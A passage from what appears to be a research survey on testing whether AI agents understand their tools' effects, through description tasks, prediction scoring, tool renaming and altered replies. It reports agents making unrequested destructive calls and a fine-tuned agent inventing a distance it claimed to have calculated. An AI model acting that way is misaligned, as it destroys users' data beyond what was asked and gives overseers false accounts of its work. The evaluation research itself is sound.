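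In each round, the model decides what kind of input would test its current hypothesis and writes that input. After seeing the result, it either revises the hypothesis or stops because it is confident. Its final answer describes the function in words.

Ashok and colleagues score this description in two ways. A language model compares it with a reference description and rates it from 1 to 5. Separately, a coding model turns the description into a program, which the evaluator runs on new inputs. With $f$ for the real function, $\hat f$ for the program and $E$ for the test inputs, the score is

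$$\text{code match} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E} \mathbf 1[f(i) = \hat f(i)]$$

There are about seven test inputs per function, and on average they exercise 99% of its branches.

Running the stated rule removes most of the judgment from scoring, but the coding model makes its own errors. It reproduced only 73.0% of the outputs even when given the reference descriptions. Its prompt also contained example inputs and outputs, so it could sometimes write the right program from a poor description. An evaluator can reduce both problems by leaving out the examples and dropping functions that the coding model gets wrong from a correct description.

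The best model, Claude-4-Opus, received a rating of 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. Stronger models have appeared since, so this rate is probably out of date.

Ashok and colleagues also ran a control that is more useful to an evaluator than the scores themselves. They asked each model to describe the functions from the two examples alone, without calling them. Most models did about as well as they had with calls. Five of the stronger ones, including Claude-4-Opus, did significantly better with calls, though the difference was small. A large part of the score therefore reflects how well a model guesses from two examples, and a trained agent could raise its score by guessing better.

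The same control helped explain a gain from training. Ashok and colleagues trained three small models to explore, using a frozen copy of each model as a critic. The critic was given the reference description, rewarded inputs that tested the current hypothesis well, and penalised stopping too early. Code match rose by about 6 points on average. Without calls, the trained models did no better than before, so training had improved how they explored and interpreted results, not their first guesses.

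### Why a fluent account can be wrong

Ashok and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, sort every failed run of the three strongest models by cause. Too little exploration accounted for 48.7% of failures, reasoning errors for 43.3%, and invented examples for 0.7%. No run failed because of badly formatted input. These shares are approximate because a language model assigned the categories.

A reasoning error here is a final description that contradicts a result the model has already seen. For example, one function merges several copies of a dictionary, which leaves the dictionary unchanged unless the number of copies is zero. Claude-4-Opus tried 19 inputs. In one test, it passed a three-entry dictionary and the number 2, and the function returned all three entries. The model still concluded that the function "returns the first 'arg1' items from the dictionary", which would have given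 two entries.

A model that explores too little can write a description that fits everything it saw but is still wrong. Another function deletes plus signs from a string. Claude-4-Opus tried "World", "world", "HELLO", "test" and the number 42, which produced an error. It concluded that the function checks that its input is a string and returns it unchanged. This description is clear and is correct for every string without a plus sign, so it would score highly on a test set with few plus signs.

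Comparing descriptions can also mislead because the reference may be wrong. In one reference description, a function looks for a capital letter *preceded* by a lowercase letter. But in the results that Ashok and colleagues print, the function returned True for "Hello", whose only capital comes first. A capital *followed* by a lowercase letter fits all the printed results. A judge would mark that correct answer down for contradicting the reference, but running the rule on new inputs would confirm it.

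Ashok and colleagues added standard software-testing advice to the prompt, such as trying boundary cases and predicting each output before making the call. Overall, the models did worse. The smaller ones struggled with the longer prompt, and the stronger ones used their calls on pairs of similar inputs.

### Explaining an agent's own tools

The functions in PAU keep no state, so a description only has to cover what they return. For most agent tools, it also has to cover what they change. Suppose an agent explores the `move_file` tool from the earlier example and writes: "Moves a file to the given folder and returns 'ok'. Returns 'file not found' if the file does not exist." This description gives the correct reply for all four recordings of the tool, but the correct state for only three, because it doesn't cover the case where the archive already holds a file with the same name.

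A coding model that turns this account into a program has to fill in what happens to the old file. If the program happens to overwrite the file, the agent gets credit for knowledge it never expressed. The evaluator should therefore count omissions separately from errors, then ask the agent what happens in the omitted case.

Checking the agent's stated rule first against the calls it has already made, and then against new ones, helps to find the cause of a failure. A contradiction with the earlier calls points to a reasoning error, while a rule that fits them but fails on new calls usually suggests that the agent explored too little. The new calls should include cases where a simple rule fails, as in the prediction tests.

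An evaluator can test whether an agent can learn a tool by giving the tool an unfamiliar name and allowing a limited number of calls. Keeping the familiar name and allowing no calls tests what the agent remembers from training, provided that the base model gets the same questions for comparison.

### Predictions an agent makes unprompted

Many models write their reasoning before each tool call, and this reasoning sometimes includes a prediction, such as "this will fail because the port is in use". Scoring these predictions shows whether the agent anticipates effects without being asked.

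*Qwen-AgentWorld* did this for runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It picked out the turns in which the reasoning explicitly predicted the environment's next state, then compared each prediction with what the terminal returned. A prediction counted as correct if the two agreed in meaning. The rise from 69.9% to 78.3% reported earlier comes from this measurement.

In training, the model practised one prediction at a time, without calling tools, and most of its reward came from a language-model judge that scored the predictions. After training, it completed 39.6% of terminal tasks, up from 33.3%. This is good evidence that practising prediction helped the model act, but it doesn't show that ordinary training on task rewards improves prediction.

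The measurement also has a selection problem, because only turns with a prediction count. Let $c$ be the share of turns that contain a prediction and $a$ the accuracy on those turns. If nobody knows what the agent expected on the other turns, the share of all turns on which it expected the right result could be anywhere in the range

$$ca \;\le\; \text{share anticipated correctly} \;\le\; ca + (1-c)$$

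If both versions made predictions on 30% of turns, the range would be almost the same before training (21% to 91%) and after it (23% to 93%). If training had instead reduced the share of turns with predictions from 40% to 30%, the share with a correct written prediction would have fallen from 28% to 23%, even though accuracy rose. A model can also raise its accuracy by predicting only when the result is obvious.

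The two versions also faced different situations because each made its predictions during its own runs. A model that makes fewer mistakes may spend more of its time in states that are easy to predict.

An evaluator can fix most of this by giving both versions the same recorded histories and letting each write its reasoning for the next step. For each version, the report should include how often it made a prediction, how accurate its predictions were, and how accurate they were on the turns where both versions made one. The agents may choose different calls from the same history, so the evaluator has to run each call from a copy of the environment at that point to score the prediction. The evaluator should put vague predictions such as "this should work" in a separate category, because the judge can accept them after almost any successful command.

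When the agent makes no prediction on a turn, the evaluator can ask for one in a separate copy of the conversation. If these predictions are about as accurate as the unprompted ones, the agent's choice of when to predict has probably not distorted the score much.

### Foreseeing damage outside the agent's view

An agent can correctly predict its next observation and still miss the main consequence of a tool call. For example, a coding agent might rename a field in one service's output, update that service's tests, and correctly predict that they will pass. It might not foresee that a billing service that reads the old field will stop working.

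Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SOFTWARE WORLD MODELS*, tested whether a model can foresee this kind of damage. They use the term blast set for the components that a change breaks. With $x_t(v)$ for the condition of component $v$ (working or broken) before the change and $x_{t+1}(v)$ for its condition afterwards, the blast set is

$$B(s_t, a_t) = \{\, v : x_{t+1}(v) \neq x_t(v) \,\}$$

The agent gets a map of the dependencies between components, but the map leaves out the components' code and some of the links. The agent first lists the components that a given change might affect, then chooses which of them to update in advance so that they keep working. Finally, the evaluator makes the change and runs everything.

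Su and colleagues trained a coding model with 3 billion parameters on up to 360 executed changes and their consequences. For comparison, they trained other versions with their own adaptations of two earlier methods. One of these methods, from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, teaches a model to predict what the agent itself will observe.

| Agent | Affected components found, synthetic systems | Services left broken, synthetic systems | Affected components found, real libraries |
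|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.4% | 0.600 | 27.6% |
| Trained with the *Qwen-AgentWorld* method | 55.9% | 0.447 | 44.6% |
| Trained on consequences for the whole system | 58.6% | 0.363 | 49.9% |

The share of affected components found is easy to inflate, since an agent that lists every component finds them all. The overall score guards against this by charging for each update as well as each broken service:

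$$J = 1 - 0.25\,n_{\text{broken}} - 0.05\,(n_{\text{updates}} + 1)$$

On the synthetic systems, training raised the mean score from 0.721 to 0.773. The formula implies that the base model made about 1.6 updates per task and the trained model about 1.7. The trained model therefore prevented more damage mainly by choosing better components to update.

It is less clear that learning specific consequences caused the gain. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control with ordinary fine-tuning. The *Qwen-AgentWorld* method also produced most of the improvement in finding affected components, which suggests that much of that improvement doesn't depend on training with system-wide consequences.

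An agent can also find many affected components by following the links on the map. A program that marked every connected component scored 0.431 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed components and false alarms, compared with 0.571 for the trained predictor. The program did better than the predictor on damage that spread through links on the map, but worse where links were missing. An evaluator should score damage that spreads through missing links separately, because an agent cannot find those links by reading the map.

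Su and colleagues also found that accuracy alone doesn't determine how useful a forecast is, because the right decision depends on the penalties. With a penalty of 0.05 for an update and 0.25 for a broken service, updating a component is worthwhile if its chance of breaking is above 0.05/0.25, or 20%. A forecast of 60% for a component whose real risk is 90% is off by 30 points but still leads to the right decision, which is to update. A forecast of 10% for a real risk of 30% is off by only 20 points but leads to the wrong decision, which is not to update.

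When agents chose among several possible changes, the predictor's pairwise ranking accuracy correlated with the loss from bad choices at −0.93, compared with −0.56 for F1. Evaluators who care about choices between calls should therefore check whether the agent ranks them correctly.

### Agents offered a simulator

An accurate forecast helps only if the agent uses it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use forecasts that are always right. Before each move, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of its environment. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice, navigating a house, operating a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

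| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without a simulator | Success with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Of the nine models tested, six did worse with the simulator, two did slightly better and one was unchanged. How often the models used the simulator varied widely on these tasks. The finding that some agents used it less than 1% of the time comes from questions about still images, where the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it on those questions.

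Requiring simulation lowered success further. In the failed runs, agents often repeated actions or kept replanning without making progress. Qian and colleagues also found that runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, perhaps partly because agents consult the simulator more on hard tasks. A prompt that encouraged simulation barely changed how often GPT-4o and GPT-5 used it.

After fine-tuning on 531 successful runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the simulator more often and did slightly better on the tasks it had trained on, but it did not improve on a new kind of task. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may use a simulator better. An evaluator can rerun the same comparison on any agent whose environment can be copied. If an exact simulator doesn't help, something besides a lack of knowledge about effects is probably holding the agent back.

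### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured knowledge and action in the same run. Each of its 160 tasks, on computers and simulated robots, has a made-up rule, such as which files to select or the order in which to stack blocks. The agent learns the rule from text or a video. Each task comes in three versions with the same goal but different rules, so an agent that always acts the same way can satisfy at most one of the rules.

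After the agent has studied the rule and before it acts, the evaluator copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks a multiple-choice question about the rule. The answer never enters the original conversation, so the question cannot help the agent with the task. A program then checks whether the run succeeded.

These are the results for GPT-6 Astra on 54 tasks with video rules, across all three versions of each task. Liu and colleagues report the first two percentages, and the range in the last row follows from them.

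| GPT-6 Astra | Computer tasks (111 runs) | Robot tasks (51 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the rule question correctly | 97.3% | 98.0% |
| Completed the task under the rule | 57.7% | 19.6% |
| Answered correctly but failed the task | 40–42% | 78–80% |

The three models that took this test identified the rule but did not carry it out in 53% to 69% of cases. Success after a wrong answer was rare, at 6% or less. Without a rule, the models completed at most 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The models therefore almost always needed to know the rule to succeed, but knowing it was often not enough.

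The robot results overstate how often an agent ignores what it knows, because they include runs that failed through poor control of the robot arm. In one run, GPT-6 Astra answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first, but the block didn't settle into its place in the box, and the agent gave up after several attempts. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually recognised the failure.

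The computer tasks are closer to ordinary tool use, but an agent can fail these too for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as trouble elsewhere in a long workflow. *ICLWorld* also tests rules set by a user, and an agent that knows which files the user wants may still not know what `move_file` does to them.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer than requests for an explanation, so a high score on them is weaker evidence of knowledge. Success in the same situation the agent saw demonstrated is also weak evidence. On 13 computer tasks, the success rate of the four weaker models fell from 84.6% to 46.2% when the evaluators replaced the items shown in the demonstration video with new ones, because these models had partly been copying the actions in the video. The two strongest models stayed above 85%.

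### Destructive calls that nobody requested

Kovalenko and Redchych used the effect labels in CAREFUL-Bench to look for careless behaviour in runs on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Their program replays every call a model made and compares it with the reference solution, counting any destructive call missing from that solution as unrequested. Under their stricter score, a run succeeds only if it passes BFCL's own check and contains no unrequested destructive calls or repeated writes.

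| Model | BFCL score | Stricter score | Unrequested destructive calls in 200 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B leads on the official score but trails Sonnet on the stricter one. The 11 open models rank in almost the same order on both scores, but the gaps between them differ.

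Many of the unrequested calls came when a tool that the agent needed was missing. In 200 conversations of this kind, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls and the smaller xLAM-2-3B made 129. Kovalenko and Redchych describe the models as substituting a destructive function for the missing one. The counts don't show whether a model misunderstood what the substitute did, or knew its effect and called it anyway instead of reporting that it could not do the task.

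To test whether information about effects would help, they then added the effect labels to each function's description and ran eight models again, without telling them to use the labels. No model's score changed by a statistically significant amount. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for the other five. Qwen3-8B's rose from 256 to 301 across all 800 conversations.

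The models may have already known the effects, since names such as `rm` and `send_message` reveal a good deal, and acted without regard to them. They may also have ignored the labels. Asking each model what the functions do, with and without the labels, would help to separate these explanations. If the labels improved the answers but not the behaviour, the problem would be that the models don't act on what they know. Kovalenko and Redchych also note that explicitly telling the models to use the labels might have changed the result.

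Models rarely asked permission, either, even in a further experiment where a scripted user could answer questions and asking no longer meant failing the turn. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed six in which it had confirmed every such call with the user, and no other model completed more than one. The user had already requested the action in these conversations, so carrying it out without asking again is often reasonable. The missing confirmations show that the models lack a habit some deployments require, but they are only weak evidence that the models don't know what the calls do.

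### Asking in the middle of a run

Evaluators can also use the copied conversation in *ICLWorld* to test whether an agent knows what its tools do. The evaluator pauses the agent just before a call that could do harm, copies the conversation, and asks in the copy what the call would change. The original run then continues without the question. For `move_file`, the evaluator would pause when the agent is about to move the new report into an archive that already holds last month's report.

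| Answer in the copy | What the agent does in the run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The old report will disappear | Renames the old report first | It knows the effect and acts on it |
| The old report will disappear | Moves the new report anyway | It knows the effect when asked but doesn't consider it, or thinks the user wouldn't mind |
| Both reports will be there | Moves the new report | It doesn't know the effect |
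| Both reports will be there | Renames the old report first | It is cautious in general, or lucky |

The question should be neutral, such as "Which files will the archive contain after this call?", because asking whether the call is dangerous suggests the answer. Since the model's choices vary, the evaluator should continue the run several times from the same point and record how often the agent makes the harmful call. Starting only from runs that were about to go wrong would exaggerate the problem, a difficulty that also affected the risk tests by Tang and colleagues. The sample should also include points where the agent had already taken a precaution, such as listing the archive.

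A second copy in which the answer stays in the conversation shows whether being asked changes what the agent does. If the agent then renames the old report, it had the knowledge but needed a prompt to use it. Qian and colleagues tried something similar on the frozen lake. When GPT-5 had to write a prediction before each move, its success rate rose from 77% to 82%, compared with 89% when it had access to the exact simulator. The gain suggests that GPT-5 had some knowledge it wasn't using, and the remaining gap is a rough estimate of what more accurate forecasts would add.

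## Changing the tools to see what the agent relies on

Asking an agent about a tool shows what it can report, but not necessarily what it acts on. To test the latter, an evaluator can change the tool and then give the agent an ordinary task. The agent may be relying on the tool's name, current description, behaviour during training or most recent reply. An evaluator can make four such changes, shown here for `move_file`.

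| Change | Example | What a well-informed agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the tool, keep its behaviour | `move_file` becomes `relocate`, with the same description | Calls `relocate` |
| Keep the name, change the behaviour and the description | `move_file` now leaves the original in place, as its new description states | Calls it, then deletes the original |
| Change the behaviour without telling the agent | The original stays in place, but the description still promises a move | Sees the original in a later listing and deletes it from then on |
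| Alter only the reply | The file moves, but the reply is "disk full, file not moved" | Lists the folder before trying again |

Renaming, an interface perturbation, tests whether the agent depends on names it saw in training. Changing a tool's behaviour and documenting the change tests whether the agent follows the current description or its memory of the tool. If the change is unannounced, the agent can detect it only through its observations, so this tests whether the agent revises a wrong expectation. Giving the agent a false reply tests whether its next call depends on what the tool returned. CTE-Bench's code edits also change behaviour, but there the model only predicts responses, whereas here the agent has a task to finish.

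### Renaming the tools in 16 environments

Gu and colleagues found the WebShop collapse mentioned earlier with a test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which they applied to 16 environments from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym. A wrapper between the agent and the environment renames the actions in the instructions and observations, translates calls that use the new names back into the original ones, and rejects calls that use an old name. The tasks and the software behind them stay the same.

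Each environment comes in two renamed versions. One replaces action names with synonyms, such as "find" for "search" and "press" for "click", and the other replaces them with meaningless tokens such as "z1" and "z2". Both keep the descriptions of what the actions do, and several reviewers checked that each synonym made the task neither easier nor harder.

The agent that collapsed on WebShop belongs to AgentLM, a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned on AgentBench recordings. Its score fell from 61.2 with the original names to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless names. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 46.0 with the original names, 56.4 with synonyms and 50.5 with meaningless names, so the shop was still usable after the renaming. But AgentLM was not built from GPT-3.5, and Gu and colleagues did not include Llama 2 in this comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the collapse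 came from the fine-tuning.

### How much of a training gain survives

Gu and colleagues tested other models before and after fine-tuning on AgentGym recordings, which allows a proper comparison. In SciWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Qwen3-8B scored 60.1 before training and 86.2 afterwards, a gain of 26.1 points. Averaged over the two renamed versions, it scored 53.0 before and 63.3 afterwards, a gain of 10.3 points. The share of the gain that survives renaming is

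$$\frac{10.3}{26.1} \approx 39\%$$

Renaming lowered the trained model's score by 22.9 points and the untrained model's by 7.0. The difference, about 16 points, is the part of the gain that depended on the training names. The trained model's drop alone would exaggerate this effect.

The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere, even for the same base model:

| Environment | Qwen3-8B's gain, original names | Gain, synonyms | Gain, meaningless names |
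|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 75.7 | 67.1 | 70.1 |
| SciWorld | 26.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| ALFWorld | 5.0 | −10.5 | −14.5 |

On WebShop, where AgentLM's performance had collapsed, this agent kept about 90% of its gain. Sensitivity to names is therefore a property of the particular trained agent rather than of the environment. In ALFWorld, the trained agent did worse than the untrained model once the names changed. With 200 tasks, chance could explain the 5-point gain there, but it is less likely to explain the drops of 10 and 14 points.

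Neither a steady score after renaming nor a lost gain from training shows whether an agent knows what its tools do. An agent that loses the gain may know what "go to" does and still write it out of habit after the action is renamed "navigate to". The counts of old-name calls support the habit explanation. On SciWorld with synonyms, the trained Qwen3-8B called an old name 3.7 times per task, compared with 0.01 for the untrained model. In one ALFWorld run, the agent kept writing "go to" even though the error message gave the new name.

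Gu and colleagues suspect that agents memorise names when they have to learn many tools from few examples. SciWorld has 26 action names and ALFWorld has 13, while SQLGym, a database environment where renaming lowered the scores of trained and untrained models by similar amounts, has only one. This is a correlation, and WebShop fits it poorly because it has just two actions. Still, in an environment with one or two tools, a score that stays steady after renaming is weak evidence that the agent understands them, since it has few names to confuse.

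The result also depends on which training checkpoint the evaluator tests. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight epochs and tested it after each one. In a database environment, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones, and later training recovered much of the loss. On SciWorld, the gap between the two scores never closed. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score on the original names may pick an unusually brittle one, and running the renamed version on every checkpoint would reveal this.

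### Offering both names at once

When the wrapper rejects old names, a habit can ruin the whole task. A gentler test offers the agent both names, tells it that they do the same thing, and counts which one it uses. With $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ for the number of calls under each name in task $k$, and $K$ tasks, Gu and colleagues define Interface Reliance as

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}+\alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}+\alpha}\right)$$

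A value of 1 means no preference, and 3 means the agent uses the training name about three times as often as the other name. The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, prevents division by zero. Gu and colleagues run every task twice, once with each name listed first, because a model may favour whichever name comes first.

Suppose an agent makes one call in a short task, under the new name, and 20 calls in a long task, all under the old name. The two ratios are $(0+1)/(1+1) = 0.5$ and $(20+1)/(0+1) = 21$. Their ordinary average is 10.75, nearly all of which comes from the long task. The formula instead takes the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.5 \times 21} \approx 3.2$. This is fairer because an agent that starts with one name tends to keep using it, so 20 calls in one task are little more than one choice.

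On SciWorld, training raised Interface Reliance from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Both models preferred the synonyms before training, Gemma only slightly, and preferred the names in the recordings afterward.

Two of the published values need care. The highest, 15.5 for an AgentLM model in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, reflects a formatting habit and not the use of tools, because Gu and colleagues renamed only the labels that mark the agent's thoughts and actions there. On WebShop, the largest AgentLM model has a value of 0.93, which suggests no preference, but its score fell from 50.2 to 2.3 or below when only the new names worked. One possible reason for this mismatch is that $\alpha$ pulls the ratio towards 1 when an agent makes few calls, and an agent that makes none gets exactly 1. Evaluators should report the number of calls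 next to the ratio and also run the test with the old names disabled.

### Keeping the name and changing the documented behaviour

Renaming tools leaves the agent's old knowledge of them correct. A stricter test is to make that knowledge wrong and tell the agent what changed. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. They trained one copy by fine-tuning it on recorded runs and another with GRPO, using rewards for correct answers and correct formatting.

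The agents answered questions about places in Beijing with 12 lookup tools. One tool gives the coordinates for a name, another gives the phone number for the coordinates, another gives the name for the phone number, and two give discounted ticket prices. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones, so an agent had to call the tools. The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions were about different places.

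The first three columns of numbers below are accuracies. The last two are the results of applying the SciWorld calculation to these results, using the base model's own score in each condition.

| Tools in the test | Base model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning | Gain surviving, fine-tuned | Gain surviving, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% | – | – |
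| One tool has a meaningless name | 22.4% | 65.2% | 86.0% | 81% | 103% |
| A familiar tool's description rules out its old use | 20.8% | 49.8% | 68.7% | 55% | 77% |
| Adult ticket multiplier changes from 0.5 to 0.1 | 28.0% | 68.9% | 92.3% | 77% | 104% |
| Order of lookups reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% | 37% | 38% |

The figures for meaningless names and for ruled-out uses are averages over three tests, each of which changed only one tool. This is one reason renaming did less damage here than in PIPE, which renames every action.

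In the ruled-out condition, a tool such as `get_adult_cost_by_name` keeps its name but is now described as calculating service fees, not ticket prices. A new tool with a different name does the old job. The fine-tuned agent sent between 8% and 23% of its calls to the ruled-out tool, depending on the tool. The agent trained by reinforcement learning sent between 0.1% and 6%, about the same as the base model. Of the two training methods, only fine-tuning had therefore made the agent more likely to choose a tool by its familiar name.

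Reading the new description did not always help. In one failed run, according to its description, the distance tool returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for testing connections. The agent wrote that it would use this distance because it had no coordinates for the two places in the question, and it gave the number as its answer.

During training, the adult ticket tool returned half the full price, and a typical question asked for the full price. In the test, the tool returned a tenth of the full price, and its description included the new multiplier. The reinforcement-learning agent's score did not fall, while the fine-tuned agent's dropped by 13.4 points. Only about a third of the questions in the dataset concern ticket prices, so if the other questions were unaffected, the fine-tuned agent's score on price questions fell by about 39 points or more.

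In one run, the tool returned a discounted price of 18.8. The fine-tuned agent wrote that the multiplier was now 0.1 and that the full price was 18.8 / 0.1, but gave the result as 94 instead of 188. The agent's result would be correct for a multiplier of 0.2, the old rate for child tickets. It quoted the new rule correctly but still produced a number from the old one, so an evaluator who had asked only for the multiplier would have overrated the agent.

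**Reversed lookups.** In training, agents looked up coordinates from a name, then a phone number from the coordinates. The test reversed the tools, so that a name led directly to a phone number. Both trained agents lost more than half their accuracy and kept under two fifths of their gain from training. Lv and colleagues found that both often assumed the old order even though the documentation gave the new one. Some tools were also renamed to match their new direction, so this test changes both names and behaviour.

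The fine-tuned agent's score on this test also jumped from 15.1% after 600 training steps, below the base model's score, to 39.7% after 800. Another run could easily reverse the order of the two training methods here. The table covers only one small model and one kind of task, although Lv and colleagues found the same trends when they replaced the distance tool with a live mapping service and trained both agents again.

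Adding a tool is a milder test of the same habits, because the agent can still use its old tools. Lv and colleagues added tools that did two lookups in one call, which made up about 1% or less of the fine-tuned agent's calls and between 4% and 15% of the other agent's. In *ToolAnchor*, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave three new image tools to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent already trained on a fixed set of search and browsing tools. On 100 visual search tasks, Tongyi made about 8% of its calls to the new tools, compared with 26% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 38% for a general-purpose Qwen3 model of the same size. When Tongyi resumed runs that had failed, it completed 23% of them if a stronger model had first replaced one decision, and 11% without that help. This suggests that habit was part of the problem, although the stronger model's step may also have contained useful information.

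### Changing the behaviour without telling the agent

Companies often change a service without notice, and an agent that knew the old behaviour well may then do worse than one that never used it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests this with agents that keep a record of their earlier tool use. After an agent has completed some tasks, the test renames a field, replaces a list of allowed values, or reverses the meaning of a number. The final task runs on the old version, on the new version, or without the earlier experience. Agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time, far less often than agents with no experience.

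That experience was in the agents' context, not their weights, but the result also matters for judging training. An agent that has accurately learned a tool's effects will be confidently wrong when they change, so an early failure after a silent change is not evidence that the agent didn't understand the tool, and may even suggest that it did. It is more useful to measure how many contradictory results the agent needs before it changes its calls.

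Changing the tools to see what an agent relies on requires a comparison session in which nothing changes, because agents vary their choices anyway. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gives agents several groups of tools that can all do the same job, only some of which work reliably. Partway through, the session splits into two branches. In one, a different group becomes reliable, and in the other, nothing changes. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their calls. Weaker models often stopped using the reliable group, whereas frontier models kept calling it alongside the others. Calling every group is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show that the agent has worked out which tools to trust.

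An unannounced change to a tool is a fair test only if the agent can detect it from what it observes. For example, if `move_file` leaves the original in place but returns "ok", the agent can discover this by listing the inbox later. The evaluator should therefore set tasks that involve such a listing, or count separately the runs in which the agent happened to make one. If the agent carries on as before, the evaluator can check whether it noticed the change by asking it what the tool now does in a copy of the conversation, as in the previous section.

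### Altering the reply

The last change tests whether the agent uses what a tool returns, without changing what the agent knows. Lv and colleagues made a tool fail and varied the message it returned. When the message named a replacement tool, the reinforcement-learning agent scored between 89% and 90%, and the fine-tuned agent between 49% and 65%. For two of the three tools tested, the base model had almost always stopped calling the failed tool after one attempt. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability, but fine-tuning removed it. Both agents did worse when the reply was empty, with the reinforcement-learning agent scoring 50% to 69% and the fine-tuned agent 46% to 62%.

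The two agents differed most when the tool reported that it was unavailable and no other tool could do the job. The fine-tuned agent wrote that it had calculated the distance and gave a figure of 10,343.2 metres, which no tool had returned. The reinforcement-learning agent wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable. In some runs it then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer, and in others it said that it could not calculate the distance.

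A task score would count both invented distances as the same failure, but only the reinforcement-learning agent had understood the reply. Its mistake was to answer anyway. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the reward, since every training question had an answer, so the agent never gained anything by stopping without one.

An evaluator can also alter a reply so that it looks normal but is wrong. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. An evaluator who tests only with error messages will therefore overestimate how carefully an agent reads. For `move_file`, a test could return "ok" when the file hasn't moved, then check whether the agent notices that the next listing still shows the file in its old location.

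### When a failure makes the same call more likely

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found that an agent can repeat a failed call for a reason other than misunderstanding the error. The experiments tested six small instruction-tuned models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on simulated office tools and program repair.

Each test item stops just after a call $a$ that fails. Gumaan measured how probable the model found the same call before the attempt, with context $c$, and after the attempt and its reply had joined the context. The reply was either the real error message $o_{\text{fail}}$, a message that the call had succeeded, or a neutral acknowledgement $o_{\text{neutral}}$ that revealed nothing about the outcome. The total change then splits into two parts:

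$$\begin{aligned}\log \frac{\pi(a\mid c, a, o_{\text{fail}})}{\pi(a\mid c)} ={}& \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a\mid c, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}{\pi(a\mid c)}}_{\text{effect of the call's text}} \\ &+ \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi(a\mid c, a, o_{\text{fail}})}{\pi(a\mid c, a, o_{\text{neutral}})}}_{\text{effect of the failure's meaning}}\end{aligned}$$

An agent that learns from the error should have a strongly negative second part. For the largest model on the office tools, the first part was +11.7 and the second +2.2. Recording the failure made the failed call more likely, and most of the increase came from having the call's text in the context, where the model could copy it.

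The other models behaved the same way. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The model's most likely continuation reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of items after the attempt and in none before it. Across all the models and both environments, the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. On program repair, the meaning of the error pushed the models slightly away from the failed program, but the copying effect was many times larger.

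Comparing the failure message with the success message is the most direct test of whether a model uses the outcome. In five of the six models, the office-tool call was at least as likely after a reported failure as after a reported success. In the smallest model, it was slightly less likely after a reported failure.

Several controls support the explanation. The increase was much smaller when the context recorded the failure of a different call. Some increase remained because the two calls shared most of their text. Padding the neutral reply to the length of the error message made little difference. Adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls also barely changed the probability, but replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the increase.

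Gumaan ran a model with half a billion parameters on 24 office tasks, and 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier one. Blocking such repeats cut the share to 8%, but the proportion of tasks solved stayed at 42%. Deleting the failed attempt from the history raised repeats to 80%, because the model then had the same context as before and, with no randomness in its choices, made the same call.

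These models are far smaller than those in current agents, the effect shrank as size increased, and Gumaan did not train them on agent tasks, so the method is more useful than the numbers. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can test a model with the three replies before and after agent training, which would help explain why repeated commands almost disappeared after GRPO in the ActObs experiments. If the trained model avoids a call after a failure but not after a success, it is using the outcome. If it avoids the call after every reply, it has learned only not to repeat itself, and it will do badly at tasks such as checking a slow job until it finishes.

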